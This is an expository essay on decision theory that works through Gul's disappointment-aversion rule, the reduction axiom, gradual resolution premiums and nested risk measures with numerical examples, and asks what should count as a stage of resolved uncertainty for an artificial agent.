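# What counts as a stage of resolved uncertainty for an artificial agent

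## Why some agents need stages at all

In decision theory, a stage is a step at which an agent treats some uncertainty as resolved and revalues what remains. For example, an agent might revalue its position after learning how a coin landed. Expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk, doesn't need stages, because only the final prizes and their probabilities matter, however many steps lead to them. Several rival theories value a gamble stage by stage, working backwards, and the value depends on where one stage ends and the next begins. Economists built these theories for people such as investors and insurance buyers. A designer could also base an artificial agent on them, but would then have to decide what counts as a stage for a machine.

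### Lotteries, independence and reduction

A lottery is a list of possible prizes with their probabilities. An 80% chance of 4000 and a 20% chance of nothing is a lottery, and so is a sure 3000, which is a single prize with a probability of 100%. In a compound lottery, the prizes are themselves lotteries, so the uncertainty resolves in more than one stage. For example, a 25% chance of entering the 80% draw for 4000 is a compound lottery. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 20% overall chance of 4000.

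An agent that follows expected utility gives each prize a numerical utility, multiplies it by the prize's probability, and adds up the results. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms must behave as if it did this. Under independence, the most criticized of these axioms, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which is preferred. The usual defence is to imagine that a coin decides whether the agent gets the lottery it chooses or a fixed third lottery. If the third lottery comes up, the choice made no difference, so the agent may as well choose as though it will get the lottery it picks.

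That defence involves two stages, a coin flip and then a lottery, but the axiom is about one-stage lotteries. Applying the defence to the axiom requires a further axiom, reduction, under which a compound lottery is worth the same as the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities.

People violate independence often and in a regular direction. *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior* (Dillenberger, 2010) cites an example in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 subjects to choose between a sure 3000 and an 80% chance of 4000, and between a 25% chance of 3000 and a 20% chance of 4000. Mixing both options of the first question with a 75% chance of nothing produces the second question, so independence requires the same answer to both. Yet 80% of the subjects took the sure 3000, 65% took the 20% chance of 4000, and more than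 half did both. No assignment of utilities fits that pair of answers. If the utility of nothing is zero, taking the sure 3000 means that the utility of 3000 exceeds 0.8 times the utility of 4000. Dividing both sides by four shows that a 25% chance of 3000 then has a higher expected utility than a 20% chance of 4000.

The pattern is a version of the paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Errors alone don't explain it well, because they should produce about as many violations in one direction as in the other. In a replication of Allais's questions that Dillenberger cites, 119 of 236 subjects violated expected utility, and only 16 of those 119 did so in the direction opposite to Allais's pattern.

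### A rule with one extra parameter

Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, proposed a model that allows this behaviour with only one more parameter than expected utility. The agent compares each possible outcome with the value of the lottery as a whole. Outcomes below that value are disappointing and count for more. In *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025) express this rule by setting the value of a lottery at the level at which expected elation equals 1 + b times expected disappointment, where b is the coefficient of disappointment aversion. The value appears on both sides of this equation, but they prove that exactly one level satisfies it. When b = 0, the rule is expected utility.

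For a simple lottery the equation takes two lines to solve. Let the lottery pay *x* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, let utility be linear in money, and call the value *v*. A win exceeds the value by *x* − *v*, and a loss falls short of it by *v*, so the balance is

*p*(*x* − *v*) = (1 + b)(1 − *p*)*v*.

Collecting the terms in *v* gives *v* = *px* / (1 + b(1 − *p*)), and with b = 1,

*v* = *px* / (1 + (1 − *p*)).

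The numerator is the ordinary expected value. The divisor is a penalty that grows with the chance of losing. Because utility is linear, *v* is also the lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the agent values as much as the lottery. The valuations that follow are a worked example that sets b to 1 for easy arithmetic, not as an estimate of the coefficient for people or machines.

The 80% chance of 4000 has an expected value of 3200. Dividing that by 1.2 gives a value of 2667, so the agent prefers the sure 3000. *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2020) expresses the same rule as a weighted average, which gives the same value. With b = 1 the disappointing outcome counts double, so its chance of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.4, while the 0.8 chance of 4000 keeps a weight of 0.8. The 4000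 therefore has two thirds of the total weight, and two thirds of 4000 is 2667.

When both probabilities are cut to a quarter, the 20% chance of 4000 is worth 800 / 1.8, or 444, and the 25% chance of 3000 is worth 750 / 1.75, or 429. The preference has flipped, which violates independence. The sure 3000 had a large advantage because it carried no penalty, while the gamble had a divisor of 1.2. Once both options are long shots, their divisors are nearly equal, so the agent prefers the one with the larger prize.

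### The plan that falls apart

Violating independence does no obvious harm while the agent faces one choice at a time, but it causes problems when the agent has to plan. Suppose the agent has a 75% chance of getting nothing and a 25% chance of reaching a choice between the sure 3000 and the 80% chance of 4000. It plans what to choose before it knows whether it will reach that choice.

Under reduction, the agent multiplies out the probabilities. A plan to take the sure amount gives it a 25% chance of 3000, worth 429, and a plan to gamble gives it a 20% chance of 4000, worth 444, so it plans to gamble. When it reaches the choice, the gamble is worth 2667, so it takes the sure 3000 instead, even though it had allowed for everything that happened in between. The agent therefore lacks dynamic consistency, which means carrying out, at each later point, the plan that it judged best at the start.

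The reversal depends on the assumption that the agent, when it reaches the choice, values only what lies ahead and ignores the 75% risk of nothing that it has just escaped. Skiadas (1998), in *Recursive utility and preferences for information*, calls the two parts of this assumption history independence and the irrelevance of unrealized alternatives. Mark Machina, an economist who has defended non-expected-utility preferences, rejects the assumption. According to Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, he holds that the agent's later preferences should take account of the risks it has already borne, so that its later choices always agree with its earlier plans. On that view, the agent in the example gambles when it reaches the choice, though it would have taken the sure 3000 if offered the same choice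 without the earlier risk. Whole-policy evaluation, in which an agent ranks complete plans once and then follows the best one, also removes the reversal.

Such assumptions strongly affect how serious the problem looks. Dekel and colleagues list published conclusions ranging from the claim that dynamic consistency places no restriction on preferences to the claim that it permits only expected utility.

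Recursive evaluation changes how the agent plans but not how it behaves on arrival. The agent values a compound lottery from the last stage backwards, replacing each sub-lottery with its certainty equivalent. Gul and Lantto describe the matching technique for decision trees, called folding back. The agent finds the best choice at each final decision point, replaces that point with the choice's value, and repeats this on the smaller tree until only the start remains. The formula the agent applies at each stage is its one-step rule, here Gul's rule with b = 1.

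In the example, the agent first values the gamble as it would on arrival, at 2667. Planning to gamble then gives it a 25% chance of something worth 2667, which the one-step rule values at 667 / 1.75, or 381. Planning to take the sure amount still gives it a 25% chance of 3000.

| | Under reduction | Under recursive evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to take the sure 3000 | 429 | 429 |
| Plan to gamble for 4000 | 444 | 381 |
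| Choice on arrival | Sure 3000 | Sure 3000 |
| Does the agent follow its plan? | No | Yes |

The plan and the later choice would also match if the numbers were different. At the start, a recursive agent evaluates each later option only by its certainty equivalent, and a larger certainty equivalent in the same branch always makes the whole plan better. The agent therefore already prefers the option it would choose on reaching that branch.

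This consistency lowers the value the agent places on a lottery resolved in stages. It values a 20% chance of 4000 at 444 when a single draw settles everything, but at 381 when a 25% draw comes first and an 80% draw follows, although the final probabilities are identical. In the two-stage version the agent applies the penalty for possible disappointment twice, and the divisors of 1.75 and 1.2 multiply to 2.1, against 1.8 for the single draw. Dillenberger calls the gap of 63 the gradual resolution premium, the amount an agent would pay to have a compound lottery resolved in one stage. An expected-utility agent with the same linear utility would pay nothing, since it values the lottery at 800 either way.

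Dividing a lottery into stages can change what this agent chooses, as well as the price it puts on the lottery. When the two plans are offered as one-draw tickets, the agent takes the 20% chance of 4000 over the 25% chance of 3000. When they are offered in two stages, it takes the 3000. With other lotteries, adding enough stages can push the agent's valuation down towards the value of the worst prize. A trader could also exploit an agent that puts two prices on the same chance.

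### Which axiom has to go

*Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom* (Segal, 1990) shows that no one-step rule can keep plans stable, depart from expected utility and still give the same value however the stages fall. The paper separates reduction from a second axiom, compound independence. Compound independence means that if the agent prefers one lottery to another, it also prefers a compound lottery that contains a ticket to the better one over an otherwise identical compound lottery that contains a ticket to the worse one. Together with continuity (small changes in a lottery never cause a jump in its ranking), the two axioms imply expected utility. Either axiom alone is compatible with every possible ranking of simple lotteries.

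Suppose the agent prefers lottery A to lottery B. By compound independence, it prefers a half chance of a ticket to A and a half chance of a ticket to C over the same arrangement with B in place of A. By reduction, it is indifferent between each arrangement and the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. So the agent prefers the one-stage mixture of A and C to the one-stage mixture of B and C. The same argument works for any proportions, which gives ordinary independence. Together with the other axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, this implies that the agent maximizes expected utility.

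An agent that departs from expected utility must therefore give up one of the two. Recursive evaluation gives up reduction, the rule for combining chances. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called this rule probably the "really critical" part of their system, in a passage that Dekel and colleagues quote. They hoped that changing the rule might make room for a liking or dislike of gambling itself, though they expected the mathematics to be hard.

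Segal also showed which assumptions can replace reduction. Dillenberger restates them as three: more money is better; preferences are recursive, which is another name for compound independence; and the agent is time neutral, meaning that it does not care which stage resolves the uncertainty as long as a single stage resolves all of it. An agent satisfies all three exactly when it values every two-stage lottery using one continuous function V on one-stage lotteries, in the following way. It uses V to find the certainty equivalent of each second-stage lottery, treats those amounts as the prizes of the first stage, and applies V again. In the example, time neutrality means that the agent pays 444 for the one-draw ticket whether the draw takes place at the first date or the second. It pays 381 only when the uncertainty is split between the two dates.

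There is some evidence that people behave like this. Yoram Halevy asked subjects to name their selling prices for four compound lotteries, and Dillenberger reports that about 60% of the subjects fitted the three assumptions. About 40% fell into the recursive group that departs from expected utility. That group priced a lottery that resolved wholly at the first stage roughly the same as one that resolved wholly at the second, and priced the one that resolved gradually lower. This supports the theory as a description of a sizeable minority, but it doesn't settle whether a designer should copy them.

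### Where economists found their stages

The idea that timing could matter in its own right predates Segal's axioms. *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (Kreps and Porteus, 1978) gave the first axioms for an agent that distinguishes between lotteries by when their uncertainty resolves. Skiadas illustrates the distinction with two lotteries. In one, a coin is tossed every day for ten years, and each head pays 100 dollars immediately. In the other, all the tosses take place today, but the payment dates are the same. Both lotteries offer the same payments on the same dates with the same probabilities, yet a person might care which one they hold. They might prefer to learn the results slowly if they fear bad news, or now if they have plans to make.

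Kreps and Porteus compared early with late resolution of uncertainty. Dillenberger compares resolution all at once with gradual resolution, and he assumes time neutrality to separate the two questions. His example is an anxious student who wants the exam grade as soon as possible but would rather wait for it than hear the marks question by question.

Recent work on the earlier question has met a similar conflict. In *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk*, Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) note that standard dynamic models generally cannot combine consistent plans, separate attitudes to time and to risk, and indifference to when risk resolves. They derive conditions that allow all three in one common problem, choosing how much to consume and how to invest the rest, and find that moderate departures from those conditions cause surprisingly little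 inconsistency. This is encouraging for applied work in finance, but it gives a designer little guidance on other kinds of problem.

All of these theories need a record of what the agent knows and when. Mathematically, this record is a filtration, a sequence of lists of the yes-or-no questions about the world that the agent can answer at each time. The first list holds only trivial questions. Later lists may be longer, and no question ever drops off, because the agent forgets nothing. The running example has three possible outcomes: the agent never reaches the second draw (75%), reaches it and loses (5%), or reaches it and wins (20%). In the two-stage version, the agent learns at the first date whether it reached the second draw, and only at the second date whether it won. In the one-stage version, it learns everything at a single date. The outcomes and their probabilities are the same in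 both versions, so the difference between 381 and 444 comes entirely from the filtrations. Skiadas builds this dependence into his theory by making each object of choice a pair, consisting of a consumption plan and a filtration.

Economists seldom had to ask where the filtration came from, because their problems already included one. Wages and dividends are paid on particular dates, as are company results announced and fund statements sent. Experimenters could set the stages themselves. In a study by Charles Bellemare and colleagues, which Dillenberger cites, each subject committed to putting the same amount into a risky investment in each of three periods. The experimenters told one group the outcome after every draw and the other group only the final result, so each report marked a stage. The group with regular reports invested significantly less on average.

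Games in which two players move simultaneously and may randomise were an early exception, because neither player sees the other's move first and so the rules do not fix an order of stages. Dekel and colleagues therefore had to consider how the players picture the game. If each player evaluates recursively and pictures their own randomising as coming before the opponent's move, a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone) always exists. If each pictures it as coming after, some games have no equilibrium, even though the payoffs and final probabilities are the same in both cases.

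This difficulty arises in nearly every problem a machine faces, because many internal and external events could serve as stages. A robot's controller receives sensor readings many times a second. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short fragments of text, one at a time. A planning program runs one calculation after another, and a theorem prover may settle a logical fact without any new observation. Suppose such a machine holds a ticket with the 20% chance of 4000, and the result arrives over a network in two packets, the first of which reports only whether the ticket passed the 25% draw. The ticket is worth 381 to a program that values its position after every packet and 444 to one that waits for the complete message.

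## How far a different division into stages can move a value

Re-staging means dividing the same uncertainty into different stages without changing the final probabilities. Splitting the 20% chance of 4000 into two draws was a small example, and it lowered the ticket's value by about a seventh. Adding more stages can remove almost all of a lottery's value or none of it, depending on what each stage reveals about the prize.

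### Delivery, processing and description

One way to re-stage a lottery is to change when information reaches the agent. If the network sends the ticket's result in one packet instead of two, the agent's filtration changes. Experimenters have similarly changed when investors receive information. Dillenberger cites a study by Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters in which students put less money into risky assets when they evaluated the outcomes more often, and a replication by Michael Haigh and John List in which professional traders showed an even stronger effect. In both studies, people who saw results more often could also adjust their investments more often. Bellemare and colleagues had every subject commit to a fixed investment, so their experiment is better evidence about the effect of information alone.

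The program can also process the packets differently, for example by waiting for the complete message before it revalues the ticket, even though the packets arrive exactly as before and nothing else outside the program has changed.

A change of description can change the value without changing how information is delivered or processed. Suppose an engineer writes a single 20% draw as a 25% branch followed by an 80% branch in the decision tree that a planning program takes as input. There is still only one draw, and the program will receive one message about it, but recursive evaluation of the tree gives 381 instead of 444.

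The arithmetic is the same in all three cases, so the one-step rule can't distinguish between them. But an agent may have good reason to care when news arrives, since early news can help it plan. It is much harder to see why a ticket's value should depend on how an engineer drew the tree.

Some changes to the division into stages leave the value unchanged, even for an agent that is sensitive to stages. Andries and Haddad (*Information Aversion*, 2014) apply Gul's rule recursively to investors and point out that adding dates on which no news arrives has no effect on the value. A new division can change the value only if it distributes the news differently among the stages.

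### One fair bit, produced in two ways

If a prize of 1 depends on one fair bit that is resolved in a single stage, Gul's rule with b = 1 values it at 0.5 / 1.5, or 1/3. Whenever a fair coin decides between a better and a worse prospect, the rule gives the better one a weight of 1/3 and the worse one 2/3. The fair-bit calculations here and below are worked examples.

Suppose three fair coins produce the bit, the agent sees them one at a time, and it wins if the majority are heads. Its chance of winning is still one half. If the first two coins disagree, the last coin decides the outcome and the position is worth 1/3. If they agree, the position is worth 1 for two heads or 0 for two tails. After a first head, the agent therefore faces an even chance of 1 and 1/3, which it values at 5/9. After a first tail, it faces an even chance of 1/3 and 0, which it values at 1/9. At the start, it faces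 an even chance of 5/9 and 1/9, which it values at a third of 5/9 plus two thirds of 1/9. This comes to 7/27, or about 0.259.

In a series of any length, a head never lowers the chance of winning, so the agent always gives heads a weight of 1/3. The value is therefore the probability of getting a majority of heads from coins that land heads one time in three. That probability is about 0.145 for nine coins, 0.042 for 25 and 0.0003 for 101. It tends to 0 as the number of coins grows, although the true chance of winning stays at one half.

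Now let the agent win if the number of heads is odd, so that the bit is the parity of the coins. The agent watches the same coins in the same order as in the majority bet, but its chance of winning stays at one half until the last coin lands, whatever the earlier coins showed. Every position before the last coin is therefore worth 1/3, so the bet is worth 1/3 for any number of coins.

According to Andries and Haddad, an agent with disappointment aversion is indifferent to an intermediate signal if and only if every possible message either fully reveals the prize or leaves the certainty equivalent unchanged. The early coins in the parity bet meet this condition because they leave the certainty equivalent unchanged. A signal that reveals the prize with some probability and is otherwise blank also meets it, whatever that probability is.

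The amount of information an agent receives is therefore a poor guide to how much that information lowers the value. Suppose the agent in the three-coin majority bet sees the first coin alone and the other two together. The first coin carries about 0.19 bits of information about the prize, and seeing it separately lowers the value from 0.333 to 0.295. A signal that reveals the prize 19% of the time, and is otherwise blank, carries the same amount of information but doesn't lower the value.

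### How low the value can go

The gradual resolution premium measures the loss. Dillenberger separates it from the ordinary risk premium, which is what an agent would pay to replace a one-stage lottery with its expected value. In the nine-coin majority bet, subtracting the risk premium of 0.167 and the gradual resolution premium of 0.188 from the expected value of 0.5 leaves 0.145. The two premiums can have opposite signs, because an agent with a slight aversion to disappointment and a strongly convex utility function can prefer some one-stage gambles to their expected values and still pay to avoid learning the results gradually.

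Dillenberger's Proposition 6 shows that the premium can take away nearly all of a lottery's value above that of its worst prize. It covers one-step rules that value a two-prize lottery as a weighted average of the prizes' utilities, where the weight on the better prize, π(α), depends only on that prize's probability α and is less than α. Under such a rule, any lottery has a multistage version with the same final probabilities whose value is as close as one likes to that of the worst prize. Gul's rule meets these conditions whenever b is positive, because its weight is π(α) = α / (1 + b(1 − α)).

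The proof starts with an even chance of two prizes and uses the majority bet, which pays the better prize if most of a series of fair coins land heads. If the number of coins is even, a further fair draw breaks any tie. A recursive agent values this bet as an expected-utility agent would if each coin had a chance π(0.5) of landing heads. Since π(0.5) is below one half, the weak law of large numbers implies that the share of heads in a long series would almost certainly be close to π(0.5) and short of a majority. The bet's value therefore approaches that of the worse prize as the number of coins grows.

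Other lotteries reduce to this case. If the better prize has a probability α below one half, a first draw gives the agent the majority bet with probability 2α and the worse prize otherwise. If α is above one half, an agent that loses the majority vote gets another majority bet, and enough repetitions cover probabilities as close to one as required. For a lottery with many prizes, the construction starts with the best two and lowers the value of that pair to the value of the lesser prize. It then combines the pair with the third-best prize and continues in the same way until it reaches the worst prize.

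Under Gul's rule with b = 1, changing how a fair bit's resolution is divided into stages can give the bit any value above 0, up to and including 1/3. A preliminary draw that chooses between a single coin flip and a long series of flips decided by majority gives the intermediate values as the draw's probability varies.

The proposition guarantees only that some staging lowers the value this much, and the parity bet shows that a long series of stages can leave it unchanged. But very ordinary processes behave like the majority bet. Andries and Haddad consider an investor whose payoff is the final value of an asset and who checks that value at regular intervals. Growth in each interval has the same distribution and is independent of growth in the others. A horizon of length 1 contains 1/*T* intervals of length *T*. If each interval has a certainty equivalent of *V*(*T*) per unit invested, the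 whole investment is worth *V*(*T*) raised to the power 1/*T*. For a diffusion, a process that moves continuously and erratically as share prices do in standard models, they show that this value falls to the worst possible outcome as the intervals shrink, so an investor who watched the price continuously would behave as if infinitely averse to risk.

Dillenberger suggests the premium may help explain why people insure cheap goods at high prices. He quotes a newspaper column by Tim Harford about a retailer that insured a $90 phone for $1.70 a week, or nearly $90 a year, when a fair price was probably closer to $9 a year. The example is only suggestive, because he leaves a formal analysis to later work and customers may overpay for many other reasons.

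### Rules that gain from splitting

Under Gul's rule, splitting a lottery into stages never raises its value if b is positive, and never lowers it if b is negative, which means good surprises count for more than disappointments. With b = −1/2, for example, the better side of a fair coin gets a weight of 2/3, and the value of the majority bet rises from 0.667 with one coin to 0.741 with three, tending to 1 as more coins are added.

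Dillenberger identifies the property that makes an agent always prefer to learn everything at once. If the agent prefers a lottery to a sure amount, mixing both with the same third lottery must not reverse that preference. This rules out reversals in the direction opposite to Allais's pattern. Certainty can add to the appeal of the sure amount, and mixing removes that advantage. Recursive evaluation replaces lotteries with their certainty equivalents and then mixes them, so under this property each replacement loses at least as much from the mixing as the original lottery would have. Dillenberger proves that, for agents that are recursive and time neutral, having this property is equivalent to never preferring gradual news.

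Many well-known rules lack this property. Rank-dependent utility, in which a prize's weight depends on its rank among the possible prizes, has the property only when it coincides with expected utility. Dillenberger gives an example in which utility equals money and the agent squares the probability of doing at least as well as each prize. Half the time, a first draw gives the agent 1 for certain. Otherwise it gives a ticket that pays 2 with probability 1/√2, about 71%, and 0 if not. The square of 1/√2 is one half, so the ticket is worth half of 2, or 1. Both branches are worth 1, so the compound lottery is also worth 1.

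In a single stage, the same lottery offers an 85% chance of at least 1 and a 35% chance of 2. The agent squares both probabilities and adds them, which gives 0.853. Splitting the lottery raises the value to 1, because the first draw moves the agent between two positions of equal value and so adds no risk that the agent would penalize.

This rule also meets the condition of Proposition 6, because squaring a probability between 0 and 1 makes it smaller. The same agent would therefore value a long enough majority bet at almost nothing. Anyone who chooses how to divide the agent's lotteries into stages can raise or lower its valuations.

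### Shrinking the penalty as the stages multiply

The value of the majority bet falls sharply because the agent applies an equally harsh rule at every stage, however small the possible gain or loss. Consider a walk of n fair coins that moves up or down by 1/√n at each coin, so the variance of its final position is always 1. Suppose the agent treats the good side of each coin as having probability 0.5 − c. Each move averages zero, but the agent values it at −2c/√n, so it values the whole walk at −2c√n. Under Gul's rule with b = 1, c is 1/6, so the walk's value is −1 for nine coins and −10 for 900, although the variance is the same.

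If c shrinks as k/√n, the square roots cancel and the penalty stays at 2k for any number of coins. Setting k = 1/6 matches the original rule for a single coin. The majority bet is then worth 0.333 with one coin, about 0.357 with three and 0.366 with nine, and converges to about 0.369. That limit is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 1/3, because the agent's pessimism lowers the mean of the walk by a third of a standard deviation. Gul's coefficient b falls from 1 with one coin to 1/4 with nine and about 0.07 with 101.

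The bet's limit depends on how fast c shrinks as n grows. If c shrank as 1/n, the bet would approach 0.5, and the agent would end up ignoring the risk. If c shrank only as 1/n^(1/4), the bet would still fall to 0.

Finance calls a risk-sensitive recursive evaluation a nested risk measure, and researchers have worked out this repair in detail. *Quantification of Risk in Classical Models of Finance* (Pichler and Schlotter, 2021) studies the binomial model, in which a share price moves up or down by a fixed ratio at each step. In one example, a buyer values the share at its average price minus β times its average shortfall below that price. If up and down moves are equally likely, this is the same as lowering the probability of an up move from 0.5 to 0.5 − β/4. The paper finds that the model has a proper limit as the steps get shorter, provided that the adjusted probability tends to one half,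 so β can't stay fixed.

They solve this by multiplying β by the square root of the length of a step. They call a family of risk measures divisible if its penalty for a normally distributed move over a short time shrinks in proportion to that time, and its other penalties satisfy a technical bound. The total penalty on a random walk then grows in proportion to the time elapsed and doesn't depend on the number of stages.

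*Expectiles In Risk Averse Stochastic Programming and Dynamic Optimization* (Lakshmanan and Pichler, 2023) applies the same repair to expectiles, which have the form of Gul's rule with linear utility. An expectile of level *a* is the value at which the average gain above it, weighted by *a*, equals the average shortfall below it, weighted by 1 − *a*. Gul's rule with b = 1 corresponds to a level of 1/3. The paper lets the distance between the level and one half shrink with the square root of the step length, as c does in the majority bet, and also obtains a penalty proportional to time.

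Making the stages ever finer doesn't make the agent indifferent to re-staging, even in the limit. The scaled agent still values the bit at 0.333 when one coin decides it and at 0.369 when a very long series does. The limit can also depend on what each stage reveals. Suppose each of many stages reveals the total of a large batch of coins, and c is k divided by the square root of the number of stages. A batch total is close to normally distributed, so its average size, ignoring the sign, is about a fifth smaller than that of a single coin's move with the same variance. For small c, the penalty is proportional to this average size. Lakshmanan and Pichler's formula for a normally distributed walk gives 0.266 in place of 0.333, and the majority bet is worth about 0.395 in place of 0.369.

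This dependence qualifies a result by Pichler and Schlotter. They show that, in standard models driven by Brownian motion (the continuous-time limit of a random walk), only one number from the original one-step risk measure matters in the limit, and it expresses the degree of risk aversion. However, they calculate that number from normally distributed moves.

*Extending Time-consistent Convex Risk Measures from Discrete to Continuous Time* (Stadje, 2010) proves convergence for rescaled one-step rules on a fair-coin walk. One of its examples is average value at risk, the average loss in the worst share of cases. For a walk in one dimension, the limit is the same for every share below one half, because each coin has only two outcomes and the bad one has probability one half. In the limit, an agent that looks at the worst 1% of cases at each step has the same valuations as one that looks at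 the worst 40%.

Stadje's theorem also requires the payoff to converge to a definite payoff on the limiting path as the number of coins grows. The majority bet meets this condition because it depends only on whether the walk ends above zero, but the parity bet fails it because changing one coin barely moves the path yet reverses the result. All the risk of the parity bet still falls on the last coin, which the scaled rule penalizes by only k/√n. The bet is worth 0.444 with nine coins, and its value tends to 0.5 as the penalty vanishes, so the same scaling that keeps the majority bet's value from collapsing removes all risk aversion from the parity bet in the limit.

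### News that comes in jumps

An agent usually learns of a breakdown all at once. Suppose the agent wins the prize of 1 if a machine survives n periods, with the same chance of survival in each period and an overall chance of one half. Each period the machine survives slightly raises the agent's chance of winning, and a breakdown immediately reduces that chance to zero.

Under Gul's rule with b = 1, this version of the bit is worth 0.333 with one period, 0.263 with nine and 0.251 with 101, and its value tends to 1/4. It doesn't fall to zero because the chance of a breakdown in each period shrinks as periods are added. The agent roughly doubles each of these chances, but the doubled chances still have a finite sum.

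Andries and Haddad prove that, in general, under Gul's rule, the value of a diffusion falls to the worst outcome as observations become more frequent, while the value of a jump process converges to a limit inside the range of possible outcomes. They conclude that investors who follow this rule should be less attentive to smooth risks than to large, sudden ones. In their model, an investor who needs information to decide how much to spend still checks the asset only at intervals, even when checking is free, and checks less often when the asset is riskier.

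In the published version of their paper, Andries and Haddad (2020) find that alerts after sharp market falls make these investors better off. Because such an alert arrives only after a sharp fall, it resembles the news of a breakdown more than continuous updates on prices. The evidence for real investors calls for caution, however, because Andries and Haddad report that John Beshears and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier experimental findings in a more natural setting, where people could use the information to make decisions.

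The square-root repair works badly for breakdowns. As b shrinks towards zero, the agent stops exaggerating the chance of a breakdown, and the value of the survival bet rises to 0.5. The table compares the three ways of producing the bit, with b fixed at 1 and with b scaled so that c = 1/(6√n).

| How the bit arises | Treatment of b | 1 stage | 9 stages | 101 stages | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
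| Majority of coins | Fixed | 0.333 | 0.145 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| Majority of coins | Scaled | 0.333 | 0.366 | 0.369 | 0.369 |
| Parity of coins | Fixed | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Parity of coins | Scaled | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.483 | 0.5 |
| Survival | Fixed | 0.333 | 0.263 | 0.251 | 0.25 |
| Survival | Scaled | 0.333 | 0.424 | 0.477 | 0.5 |

Madan, Pistorius and Stadje (2013), in *On dynamic spectral risk measures, a limit theorem and optimal portfolio allocation*, develop a scaling for jumps. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of average values at risk for different shares of the worst cases. In effect, it replaces the probability *p* of a loss larger than some amount with a higher probability Ψ(*p*). Applying such a measure at every step of a time grid gives an iterated spectral risk measure. Their theorem makes the exaggeration depend on Δ, the length of a step. For probabilities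 up to one half, it requires approximately

Ψ(*p*) = *p* + ΔΓ(*p*/Δ),

where Γ is a fixed function that doesn't change with the grid. An event that happens at a rate λ has a chance of about λΔ in one step, and the formula adds ΔΓ(λ) to it. The exaggeration is therefore the same fraction of the true chance whether the steps are long or short. Under this scaling, they prove that the iterated measures converge to a continuous-time measure that doesn't depend on any grid. The theorem covers payoffs such as a call option, the average of a price over time and its running maximum. It doesn't cover Gul's rule, because, as Lakshmanan and Pichler note, expectiles are not spectral risk measures.

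Madan and colleagues use a count of jumps to show why some scaling is necessary. Their payoff is the number of large upward jumps minus the number of large downward ones. At each step, the measure adds a charge equal to the gap between the true and distorted probabilities of a jump. There are 1/Δ steps of length Δ per unit of time, so the total charge converges as Δ approaches zero only if the gap shrinks in proportion to Δ.

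In a simplified version, a position loses 1 at each large jump, and each of n steps has a 1/n chance of a jump, so the expected loss over the whole period is 1 for any n. If the agent raises every probability to the power 2/3, whatever the length of a step, it charges n × (1/n)^(2/3) in total, which is the cube root of n. The charge is therefore 10 with a thousand steps and 100 with a million.

The scaling for jumps would also fail on the majority bet. Because Γ is bounded, the formula changes the chance of each fair coin by an amount of order 1/n. This is too small to leave any penalty in the limit, so the bet would be worth 0.5. A one-step rule for an agent that faces both steady fluctuations and sudden breakdowns could include a separate correction for each. Both corrections depend on the length of a step, so the designer would also have to choose a clock to measure it.

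## Stages as observations: sensor readings, time steps and tokens

On the simplest account, a stage ends whenever the agent observes something new. Economists used this rule when they based stages on the dates when wages or company results arrived. A machine's observations would be its sensor readings, network messages and, if it is a language model, perhaps its tokens.

### The case for observations

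An agent can only act on what it has observed. If it observes nothing new between two moments, it has no reason based on its inputs to revalue anything. Observations also don't depend on how an engineer writes the problem down, so the agent still values the ticket with the 20% chance of 4000 at 444 however many branches the decision tree has, as long as a single message reveals the outcome.

Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, make this idea precise. In finance, a risk measure is law invariant if it depends only on the probabilities of the possible payoffs. Adapted law invariance is a weaker property that lets the measure also depend on how information about the payoff arrives. They record both in an iterated distribution. At the last date before the payoff, the agent has a probability for each possible payoff. One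 date earlier, it has a probability for each set of payoff probabilities it could have at the last date, and so on back to the start. Two payoffs with the same iterated distribution must get the same value.

Suppose a machine wins a prize of 1 if two binary readings, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, are both 1. If the readings arrive in turn, the first leaves the machine with either a 50% chance of the prize or no chance. If both arrive at the second date, the machine still has a 25% chance after the first date. The overall chance of winning is 25% either way, but the iterated distributions differ, so the values may differ too. The sensor and token valuations here and below are worked examples that use Gul's rule with b = 1. Under this rule, the prospect is worth 0.25 / 1.75, or 1/7, if the readings arrive together, but only 1/9 if they arrive in turn, because the machine then starts with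 a 50% chance of a position worth 1/3.

The main theorem covers agents that plan consistently over a fixed number of dates, count every possible loss that has a positive probability, and satisfy a continuity condition. Such an agent is adapted-law invariant exactly when it evaluates recursively, applying a fixed rule at each date to the probability distribution of its own valuation at the next date. The proof uses the fact that the agent's initial valuation determines all its later ones. If the rule at some date depended on details of the past, shuffling past outcomes while preserving their probabilities and the order of the news could change the value without changing the iterated distribution.

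Gul's rule with linear utility and b ≥ 0 meets the theorem's conditions. An agent that used b = 1 after a red light and b = 2 after an equally likely green one would not be adapted-law invariant. Lakshmanan and Pichler let the degree of risk aversion depend on the history of observations, so an agent that used all of that freedom would not, in general, be adapted-law invariant either. The rule may still change from date to date. With b = 1 at the first date and b = 0 at the second, two readings that arrive together are worth 1/7 on the first date and 1/4 on the second.

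The iterated distribution also includes news about when other news will arrive. Suppose a fair coin, which has no bearing on the prize, decides whether the machine gets its two readings together or one after the other. If the machine learns the coin's result in advance, it moves to a position worth either 1/7 or 1/9, and the bet is worth 0.122 at the start. If it finds out only when the first reading arrives, with or without the second, the bet is worth 0.128.

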